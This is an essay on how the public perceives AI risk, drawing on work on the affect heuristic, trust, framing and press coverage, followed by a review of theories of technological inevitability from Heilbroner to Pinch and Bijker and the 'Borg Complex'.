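People tend to consider a thing safe if they consider it useful. In the world at large, though, risk and benefit tend to go together, because people don't put up with dangerous things that are also useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both how risky and how useful a thing is by consulting their feelings about it, which psychologists call "affect". On this account, people who like mobile phones will call them both beneficial and safe.

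People might instead be weighing pros against cons and reporting the balance, whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each answer. Careful weighing takes time and a feeling doesn't, so if feelings were responsible, time pressure should strengthen the inverse link between the two ratings. It did. Across the 23 items, the average correlation between a student's rating of risk and of benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. Mobile phones went slightly the other way, and a student-by-student comparison of the two groups fell just short of significance even on a lenient test, which isn't surprising with only 54 students. Their second experiment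 gave people favourable or unfavourable information about things such as nuclear power, and it shifted judgements of both risk and benefit, as expected if feelings drive both.

If opinion about AI works like this, people's worries about its various risks should be correlated, and they are. Clearer Thinking, a website that studies reasoning, asked about sixteen concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and found one strongly dominant factor behind the answers, so a person very worried about one concern tended to be worried about the rest. In the 2023 survey, answers about extinction and personal harm were correlated closely enough for Bullock and colleagues to average them into a single score. Some of this correlation may come from a habit of ticking high numbers, which would produce the same pattern in the data. Still, it suggests that someone who dislikes AI for filling the internet with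 junk will also rate its catastrophic risks higher, though the junk is no evidence about catastrophe.

Perceived benefits may affect people's overall judgment of AI more than perceived risks do. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared academic AI experts with the general public and found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI. In judging AI's overall value, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

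*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters, found the same gap on likelihood. Voters rated eighteen large-scale harms, from discrimination to terrorist weapons, as more probable than the experts did. Experts may know more, but the affect heuristic suggests that they may also rate AI's risks low because they like AI, and neither survey can separate these two explanations.

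In a German study, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked a representative sample to rate many possible developments in AI. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports that how likely people thought a development was had little or nothing to do with how risky or beneficial they thought it. This runs against the simple view that feelings drive all opinion about AI. The respondents believed AI was here to stay and, on the whole, thought poorly of it. Like the Americans who expect superintelligence and oppose it, they seem to separate what they expect from what they want.

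### Trust in the people in charge

When people can't judge a hazard themselves, they judge the people managing it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities perceived less risk, but mainly from hazards they knew little about. AI is an obvious candidate for this effect. Bernal applied the same idea to distrust of atomic energy, remarking that the public knew little about atoms but plenty about men. Slovic argued in the 1990s that one accident or lie destroys more trust than a long uneventful record can build.

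The link between trust and policy is clearest in the 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues used, which came from a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The data are now dated, as the organisers questioned the 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited them through commercial web panels, which are an imperfect way to sample the public. The main AIMS survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), had already found that people saw AI as more threatening in 2023 than in 2021.

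Bullock and colleagues tried to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms, including AI smarter than humans. Age, sex, income, politics and similar traits explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in support. Older people and women were somewhat more in favour of both policies, conservatives were somewhat more in favour of bans, and education made no difference. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies raised the share explained to between 20 and 28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent. The table gives the standardised coefficients, which are the number of standard deviations support changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay constant.

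| Predictor | Slowing, trust only | Slowing, with risk added | Bans, trust only | Bans, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

It is tempting to read the top row as "people who trust the government want AI slowed down". They don't, particularly. The plain correlation between the two is −0.05, about zero. The coefficient is positive because it compares people who trust the government to different degrees but trust AI companies and AI technologies equally, and such people are unusual. Trust in government has a correlation of 0.50 with trust in the companies and 0.39 with trust in the technology, both of which go with opposing a slowdown. The sums nearly reproduce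 the plain correlation:

0.23 − (0.50 × 0.27) − (0.39 × 0.37) ≈ −0.05

Among Americans, support for slowing AI is associated with trusting the government more than the companies, so a general rise in trust in institutions would probably not change that support.

Two of the three questions in the measure of trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI effectively. On the one question that asked about trust directly, people who trusted the government more were less keen on slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). The measure's positive coefficient may therefore largely reflect the belief that regulation can work. If so, the people who want AI restrained are partly those who think it can be, and a widespread belief that nobody can control AI would reduce support for trying. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the belief or the support came first, and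 people who want regulation may persuade themselves that it would work.

The large coefficient on perceived risk needs the same care in interpretation. Someone who agrees that AI will probably cause extinction, and then agrees that governments should ban AI smarter than humans, has arguably expressed one opinion twice. Still, fear strongly predicted support for restraining AI in the survey, while party, schooling and income were weak predictors.

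Later surveys help explain the fear. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed American adults about possible results of AI. Concern varied with people's experience of chatbots, their general trust in science, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation for new technology. The last of these is a general attitude to technology that people bring to AI.

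### Agenda-setting, framing and elite cues

Most people's feelings about AI respond to what they learn from the news. Communication researchers distinguish several ways in which coverage can change opinion. The most modest is agenda-setting, in which the news changes which issues people think about without necessarily changing their opinions on them. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked a hundred undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the local coverage of each issue. The two rankings almost matched. That could also happen because editors print what readers already care about, so Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues later ran an experiment in which they paid people to watch altered newscasts for a week. Viewers whose newscasts carried extra stories about weaknesses in American defences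 came to rate defence as a more important problem. This happens because people judge an issue's importance by how easily it comes to mind, and recent news is easy to recall.

Agenda-setting changes an issue's salience, or how much it affects what people pay attention to and how they vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by campaigners and policy staff, points out that the public broadly wants strong regulation of AI but ranked AI low among other issues. Politicians can usually leave an issue with low salience to officials and industry, even when opinion on it is lopsided. This partly explains why so little followed from the large majorities for regulation that had existed since at least 2023.

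Public attention to a risk can jump after an event that does little damage. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some hazards that experts call minor set off strong reactions. They argued that hazards interact with psychology, institutions and culture, which can magnify or dampen the public response. Slovic similarly proposed that accidents work as signals. A small failure in a technology that people don't understand can make them suspect that its managers don't understand it either, while a train crash that kills dozens may teach them nothing new about trains. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this pattern well. The models did limited harm, but within weeks members of Congress were asking a campaigner how much time was left.

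Framing is presenting an issue in a way that makes some aspects stand out more than others. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. When they said that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, 22 per cent did. Political frames usually differ in more than wording. A speaker who calls AI a race with China and one who calls it a danger to children are picking different facts, and each listener then judges AI by the considerations the speaker has brought to mind. Frames also affect some people more than others. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

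Films supply some of the most common frames. AI specialists interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the public got its picture of AI from science fiction. One of them observed that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. In terms of the affect heuristic, a vivid story attaches a feeling to an abstract idea, and people then use that feeling as their judgement.

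An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or expert that people use instead of studying an issue themselves. A voter with no view on data centres can still adopt her party's position if she hears it and trusts the source. The political scientist John Zaller reasoned from these two conditions that people who follow politics closely will agree with leaders when leaders agree, and will split furthest when leaders split by party, because they hear the most cues and know which to ignore.

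American leaders haven't divided by party over AI as they have over climate change, and neither has the public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found, as in 2022, that AI wasn't a polarised issue. The same survey found a partisan gap in trust that scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from scientists, so a dispute between the parties over AI could follow that gap. If Democrats write rules for AI and President Trump fights them, Zaller's theory predicts that the agreement among voters won't last.

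### What newspapers have printed

Content analysis counts press coverage by theme or tone. The longest series for AI covers the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million articles and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to mark each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and to tick any hopes and fears it expressed.

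Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding for the field collapsed, and reached its low point in 1995. It climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Hope for AI in health care grew, and complaints that the field was making too little progress faded. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of the technology more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

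The tripling is less solid than it sounds, because the workers found loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, so a few articles could change a year's figure considerably. To catch rare themes, Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if even one of its three readers marked the theme. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were false positives. Fast and Horvitz worked at Stanford and Microsoft, though nothing in their method obviously favours an optimistic result. They used the Times as a stand-in for public opinion because no other source went back so far, but a newspaper's optimism more directly reflects the views of its journalists and their sources.

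News coverage of AI has drawn disproportionately on business sources. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 British articles about AI. Nearly 60 per cent were about a company's product or announcement. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

ChatGPT changed the tone of at least some press coverage. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines after its release, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite their work in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* as evidence that alarming coverage often follows the narrative that AI could cause human extinction. Extinction had been one fear among many in the New York Times, but now it was on front pages, and heads of AI companies had signed warnings about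 it. Some critics thought this attention was disastrous for people already suffering from AI's ordinary faults.

### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial asking people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out catastrophe. These critics assume that attention is fixed, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased software and faked video. Agenda-setting theory gives this assumption some support, since a front page has limited space. The affect heuristic suggests instead that if people have one general feeling about AI, bad news of any kind should make all its dangers look worse.

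In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how headlines about AI affect people's views of its risks. They ran three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through the research website Prolific, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. All participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

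The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some would look significant by chance. They adjusted the p-values in the last column to account for this. A value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
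| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
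| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made AI look more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not reliably make immediate harms look smaller. Nearly every estimate suggests they made those harms look larger, and the February estimate is statistically significant, much as one would expect if a general feeling about AI influenced both judgments.

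The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Critics had feared this kind of crowding-out, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check such findings. It had 4,800 people each rate every kind of harm, and the effect disappeared. The published p-value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the June effect, so a drop as large as May's is very unlikely, but a tiny one remains possible.

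Participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, this means human extinction would matter about as much as biased hiring software, which surely few people believe. More likely, the ratings reflect how strongly each subject makes people feel, and any survey that asks people to rate catastrophes may have the same problem.

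The experiment also tests only how one short reading affects individuals, not how institutions allocate their budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human, makes this distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The review sets their result beside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI obscure documented social and environmental harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It doesn't dismiss existential risk, but objects to wealthy countries ranking it first, arguing that this pulls investment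 into the digital economy while poorer people bear the costs.

Settling that dispute would take a record of what legislatures and funders did before and after 2023, which experiments with headlines cannot provide. In American politics, there are at least some signs that the two sorts of concern appear together. When Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control, he also raised jobs, privacy and children.

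Campaigners worry that extinction warnings don't do enough. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that such messages haven't produced lasting mobilisation, partly because of how people process such dangers, and recommends talking about harms closer to people's everyday lives. That was a fair description in November 2025. Ten months later, legislators crowded into Nate Soares's meeting to hear about catastrophe, but by then a breach had occurred that people could cite. Warnings may not move people until an event like that happens.

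### The charge of technopanic

A "technopanic" is a moral panic about a new technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, developed the idea in the early 2010s, mostly in writing about the internet. He argued that adults have feared each new medium for what it might do to the young, that journalists and politicians gain from exaggerating the threat, and that the result is regulation against harms that never happen. Thierer, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley, of the pro-innovation Abundance Institute, have since called the alarm over AI a technopanic. Weiss-Blatt also says that the press has mistaken a campaign for a consensus, and she traces much of the talk of extinction to a fairly small network of organisations with wealthy backers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

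Critics of AI risk advocacy are right that philanthropists with a particular view of the future have paid for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk, and that reporters don't always mention it. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute also commission polls on policies they campaign for. But funding explains why an argument gets attention, not whether it is right. The critics have interests too, since the Abundance Institute exists to promote the technologies at issue.

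The charge of moral panic does not explain public concern about AI very well. Panics over comic books and video games arose mostly among adults who didn't use them, and faded as comics and games became ordinary. Concern about AI, by contrast, has risen along with chatbot use. If the press had manufactured the fear, headlines should also have a large effect, but five frightening ones moved readers in Hoes and Gilardi's study by a quarter of a point on one question. Years of such headlines might do more, but nobody has measured that.

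The comparison with past panics also has a selection problem. People call an old fear a panic once they know it came to nothing, so the comparison leaves out fears that proved justified. The warnings about leaded petrol in the 1920s looked like needless alarm to the companies selling it. History can show that people often fear new technologies too much, which is a reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show whether the fear of AI is justified.

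*Big bang, low bar* responds to the Nature editorial with a different argument, that even a small chance of a vast disaster is too large to ignore. Kaplan's objection about aliens still applies to this argument, which works best against people who accept that AI might be catastrophic but want to change the subject anyway.

### Warnings as advertisements

Other critics think AI companies are too powerful and their products overrated. In a 2023 essay, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called the talk about the end of humanity hype. A company that warns its product could destroy the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the danger. The warning also shifts attention from what the company is doing now to what a future system might do.

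*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and gives technology executives more prominence, all of which distract from the harms AI is doing today. The paper finds most of these links weak. Investment and talk of extinction did rise together in 2023, but the release of ChatGPT would explain both, and more investment in AI need not mean less attention to its present faults. The paper takes executives' lobbying more seriously, because those who resist binding rules while offering to regulate themselves certainly could draw attention away from current harms. As evidence against deliberate distraction, it cites agreements that restricted OpenAI's staff from making criticism of any kind. A company that hoped to use talk of extinction to hide present harms would have had no reason to silence people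 who wanted to talk about extinction.

Evidence on public opinion also weighs against the claim that warnings about AI risk are advertising. In Bullock and colleagues' data, no belief was more strongly associated with wanting to slow or ban advanced AI than the belief that it is dangerous, so such warnings would be a poor way to attract customers. The warnings could still be aimed at investors, or at governments deciding whom to consult, but that would not explain why ordinary people are worried.

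Some of the people who warn of catastrophe also build the systems that might cause it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was not founded until that December, so he had no such product to advertise. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, along with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. That year he also asked the Senate to license the most powerful systems, while his company lobbied in Brussels to soften the European Union's AI Act. Other signatories had less to gain, including Hinton, who said he had just left Google to speak freely.

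The heads of AI laboratories may be sincere about the danger and believe that someone will build the technology anyway, so it had better be them. That reasoning depends on the claim that AI is inevitable. A less charitable reading is that they support licensing because it suits companies that can afford the lawyers and keeps out rivals that can't. Both could be true of the same person. The lobbying in Brussels is a reason not to take every public request for regulation at face value, but it is weak evidence about whether the laboratory heads are right about the danger, which doesn't depend on their motives.

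These warnings are elite cues that people have reasons both to believe and to doubt. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people believe a speaker more readily when he argues against his own interest, and an executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be doing so. But listeners can see that he keeps building it, and may conclude that he doesn't mean it. In the 2023 survey, far more people doubted than believed that the makers of large language models put safety before profit. A warning from someone people distrust may still frighten them, because they can take it as an admission, but it is much less likely to persuade them that he should be in charge.

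## What it means to call a technology inevitable

When the head of an AI laboratory says that somebody will build the technology anyway, he is making an inevitability claim: he is saying that it will arrive whatever people decide. So is the truck driver who told the AP that he could do nothing about driverless trucks. But the laboratory head means that someone will invent the technology, while the driver means that haulage firms will buy it and put him out of work. People use "inevitable" for at least four different claims:

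- Invention: someone will work out how to make the technology.
- Spread: people or firms will take it up in large numbers.
- Form: it will settle into one particular design.
- Effects: it will change society in a certain way, whatever laws and customs people adopt.

The claim about invention can be true when the other three are false, as it was for electric railways. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' letters and notebooks for inventions that several people had made independently between 1420 and 1901. The technology writer Kelly (2010) reports in *Convergence* that they found at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to railways on their own. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was perhaps inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

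The electric railway was probably inevitable as an invention, but its adoption was not. Swiss trains run almost entirely on electricity and American freight trains almost entirely on diesel, although engineers in both countries have known how to electrify a line for over a century. Countries that electrified also chose different systems. France, Germany and the Netherlands have different standard voltages, so a locomotive that crosses their borders has to carry equipment for each. The effects varied too. In Los Angeles, Henry Huntington ran electric lines out to land he owned and wanted to sell for housing, and the city spread along the tracks. In Zurich, the city government ran the trams, and the city stayed compact. Geography and income help explain the difference between the two cities, but so do decisions about who owned the tracks and the land.

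### Heilbroner and the order of inventions

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Heilbroner (1967) cautiously defended it in *Do Machines Make History?*, which Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) reprints as the article that renewed the debate among historians. Heilbroner began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He then asked whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society.

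Heilbroner thought that the order in which technologies develop was roughly fixed, for three reasons. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a shared frontier of knowledge. Technology also advances step by step, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he believed that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. This last piece of evidence is weak, because those predictions could be wrong.

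He also explained why there might be an order. Inventors can't go far beyond what people of their time know, and they depend on other industries for parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and without a metalworking industry they could not have made profitable engines.

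Heilbroner went too far when he wrote that no society could reach hydroelectric power before it had mastered steam. A hydroelectric plant uses no steam, and its turbine developed from the water wheel. The plant does need precise metalwork, which in Europe developed alongside steam engines, but the European order of events doesn't show which steps were necessary. Heilbroner admitted that it is easy to mistake sequence for cause in this kind of reasoning, and that he knew of no empirical studies.

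The order in which technologies develop would look less fixed if separate civilisations that wanted better tools had developed them in very different sequences. Critical Maas' essay *No True Scotland* describes how a determinist could dismiss such evidence by replying that a society with a different path was never truly technological. Unless the determinist defines a technological society without reference to its path, no evidence could refute the claim that the order is fixed.

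Simultaneous invention is Heilbroner's strongest evidence, and the political theorist Langdon Winner discusses it at length in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had a telephone in 1876. Winner quotes the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who thought that if neither man had existed, someone else would have produced one within a year or two.

People sometimes infer more from simultaneous inventions than the cases support. Lists of these cases include only things that were invented, so they can't show how many possible inventions nobody thought of. Many of the inventors had read the same journals and hoped to sell to the same customers, so they were less independent than they look. The cases are also poor evidence that a technology had to take a particular form. Heilbroner himself quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who studied the sociology of invention and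 counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control births. With that many options, people may have been bound to find some way to fly, but not any particular one.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy imagines rerunning history from shortly after the first humans appeared. Chance would matter because inventors try only a few of the many possible combinations of existing techniques, and whatever gets an early lead, often by accident, tends to keep it. But nature would work by the same rules in every rerun, and the useful combinations may be few. Clancy concludes that the timing, sequence and details could differ a great deal, while the major kinds of technology would probably appear eventually. Nobody can run the experiment, but his distinction is sensible. The claim that an invention is inevitable is more plausible for a broad kind of technology over a long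 period than for a particular product in a particular decade.

Heilbroner was more careful about whether technology imposes a kind of society. He argued that it shapes how work is organised, since a steam-powered factory needs workers who come to one place and work while the machine runs, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill gives us the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. The view would be weaker if people often organised work very differently around the same machines, and sometimes they have. In the 1950s, researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London found miners in Durham working similar coal faces with the same equipment under two different systems.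 One gave each man a single task, and the other let teams share the tasks among themselves.

Heilbroner argued that the spread of a technology depends on society. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but neither country took them up. The method succeeded in America because the government supported it and labour was expensive. He also limited determinism to a period of history in which technical change had sped up and the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected determinism to remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology.

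### Ellul and technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a stronger claim. By "technique" he meant rational methods of every kind, from machinery to management, and he wrote that technique had become a reality in itself, with its own laws. Winner reduces the argument to three conditions: people everywhere are willing to look for new techniques and use them, organisations exist to find them, and there is a stock of older techniques to combine. As long as all three hold, techniques multiply, and someone will invent almost any advance that the existing stock makes possible.

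Ellul was describing technique as a whole. He accepted that barriers can stop any single technique, so his theory doesn't show that a particular technology is unstoppable. He also told his American readers that things would go as he described only if people failed to assert themselves.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Ellul's view. A country that chooses its research carefully would not, because he thought such choices made no difference to technology as a whole. Winner asks whether theorists like Ellul find human beings insignificant because they assumed it at the start. A fair test would be whether a society that met all three conditions could still steer its technology as a whole towards aims it had chosen, over a long period. It is unclear how anyone would measure that.

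Winner looked for scientists who had felt carried along the way Ellul describes. Werner Heisenberg was a prisoner of the Allies when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. He later recalled telling his fellow prisoners that Otto Hahn bore no special responsibility for discovering nuclear fission, since someone else might have found it a few years later. J. Robert Oppenheimer said in 1954 that in 1949, when the plans for the hydrogen bomb were poor, people could still argue against it. By 1951, he said, the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

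Heisenberg was probably right about fission, which Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered with equipment that would fit on a table. But the American bomb took a government about three years and more than 100,000 workers, and very few states could have done the same in 1945. When a technology needs that much money and labour, fewer people can take over if one declines to work on it. Oppenheimer's remark shows that a clever design can win over people who had doubts, but they still made a decision.

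According to Winner, the strictest form of determinism is the view that technology is the fundamental condition of all social life and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. He objects that climate, religion, markets and politics also matter, and that nobody can isolate one cause well enough to rank it above the others. But he doesn't conclude that people are in charge. The Society Pages, a sociology website, explains his point with cars, which need roads, petrol and traffic control, which in turn depend on other things. People commit to the whole network gradually, without realising how hard it will be to leave.

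### Hughes and technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how technological systems grow. In an interview in American Heritage's *We Get Technology We Deserve*, he said Thomas Edison invented a whole system of lighting, not just a bulb. Hughes argued that society shapes a young system easily, but the system becomes harder to change as money, skills and institutions build up around it. He called this technological momentum.

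One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built large plants that used high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. After the war, the company had costly equipment and expert engineers with too little to do, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that this petrol couldn't compete. The company, by then part of the IG Farben combine, kept making it and at the end of 1933 accepted a guaranteed price from Hitler's government. Nobody had planned this when the first ammonia plant opened, but each step made the next one more attractive to people who already had the equipment.

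A technology's momentum still leaves room for choice, especially early on. In the 1880s Edison's companies supplied direct current and their rivals supplied alternating current. Alternating current won largely because transformers could change its voltage cheaply, which made it practical to send over long distances, and no equivalent device existed for direct current. Engineers have since developed one, and power companies now send direct current through many long-distance lines and undersea cables. Alternating current's success therefore depended partly on which problem engineers happened to solve first.

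Hughes's view implies that large, old systems are harder to redirect than small, new ones. Film photography is a difficult case for him because it had factories and laboratories all over the world, yet lost most of its business within about a decade of good digital cameras appearing. Momentum may protect a system better from reformers than from a superior rival. Reformers also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only while its harms are still unknown.

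### Pinch and Bijker's bicycle

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that social groups decide what form a technology takes. This approach, the social construction of technology, treats a design as the outcome of disagreements over what problem it should solve.

The fashionable British bicycle of the 1870s had its pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals moved the machine one wheel circumference forward, so a 54-inch wheel covered about 14 feet. Riders who wanted more speed needed a bigger wheel, limited by the length of their legs, and they sat high enough to be thrown over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker pointed out that this was a different machine to different people. Athletic young men liked the danger and the chance to show off, while older riders and women in long skirts considered it unsafe. Makers responded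 with tricycles, smaller front wheels and, from 1879, a low bicycle with a chain that drove the back wheel.

The air-filled tyre, which John Dunlop introduced in 1888, settled much of the argument. It was meant to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, thought it ridiculous. When riders using it began to win races, the sporting cyclists came to see it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker use the term closure for the end of a dispute when each group regards its problem as solved, even if the problem has changed along the way. By the late 1890s, "bicycle" meant a low machine with a chain and air tyres.

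An engineer might reply that the better machine won. If the front gear has twice as many teeth as the rear one, a 27-inch wheel goes as far per turn of the pedals as a 54-inch wheel driven directly, so a good chain removed the high bicycle's advantage. If groups with very different wants and no contact with one another all arrived at the same design, that would count against Pinch and Bijker. Bicycle makers copied each other, so the bicycle's history can't be used to test this.

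Racing bicycles are upright today partly because of a ruling, not only because of engineering. In 1933 Francis Faure rode a recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back, and broke the record for distance cycled in an hour. The following year cycling's governing body excluded recumbents from its records.

Social construction has a weakness similar to Ellul's, because a historian who knows which design won can usually find a group that wanted it. Winner later complained that its supporters explained how technologies came about but paid little attention to their consequences or to people who had no say in the design. Pinch and Bijker offer much less on the effects of technology than Heilbroner or Hughes.

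### Why the past looks inevitable

Few people have heard of Faure's recumbent, which is part of why the modern bicycle seems the only one possible. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted by L. M. Sacasas in *Resistance Is Futile* in the newsletter The Convivial Society, has written that we lack a full picture of the alternatives that once existed and how people eliminated them. We see what survived and assume there was no other path. Successful technologies leave behind factories, manuals and people who know how to use them, while others may leave only some patents and a prototype. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one could have predicted an outcome, adds to the effect.

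Factory machinery has a lost alternative of this kind. In the late 1940s General Electric and other companies built machine tools that recorded a skilled worker's movements as he made a part by hand, then repeated them. The American air force instead paid for numerical control, in which programmers in an office wrote the instructions. The historian David Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control away from the shop floor. It also had technical advantages, such as being able to cut curved aircraft parts that were too complex to make by hand.

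Technology Stories' *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* argues that historians who ignore the alternatives implicitly endorse the path that people took. Historians can also be too generous to alternatives, because a design that nobody finished never had a chance to fail. In the most convincing cases, people built the alternative and it worked, but something other than its performance held it back. The recumbent bicycle meets that standard, and the recording machine tool meets most of it. More recently, Alonso's *Cuando el futuro de nuestro pasado resulta no ser el presente* examined three episodes that shaped the internet and the Web, and found that in each one, more common and more expected options were available than the one people adopted.

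### The Borg Complex

People also call technologies inevitable to persuade others. In 2012 Sacasas began calling this habit a "Borg Complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. His original guide, The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013), applies the term to technologists and writers who assert or assume that resisting technology is futile. It lists eight symptoms, including unsupported claims for a technology, lip service to people's worries, "Luddite" as a casual insult, and warnings of a bleak future for those who refuse to adapt. Some of these people believe in technological determinism, and others have something to sell. Sacasas adds that the diagnosis doesn't show their claims to be false.

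Asking what would prove a speaker wrong helps distinguish a forecast from an attempt to end debate. The Frailest Thing's *The Borg Complex Case Files* (2013) quotes Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote, on Google Glass, glasses with a small built-in display. Libin predicted that in as little as three years he would not look at the world without such glasses, and that going without them would seem "barbaric". This was a forecast because it had a date, and it was wrong. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015. The prediction was also close to a sales pitch, since Evernote was spending time on plans for the glasses and "barbaric" is a value judgment rather than an estimate of demand.

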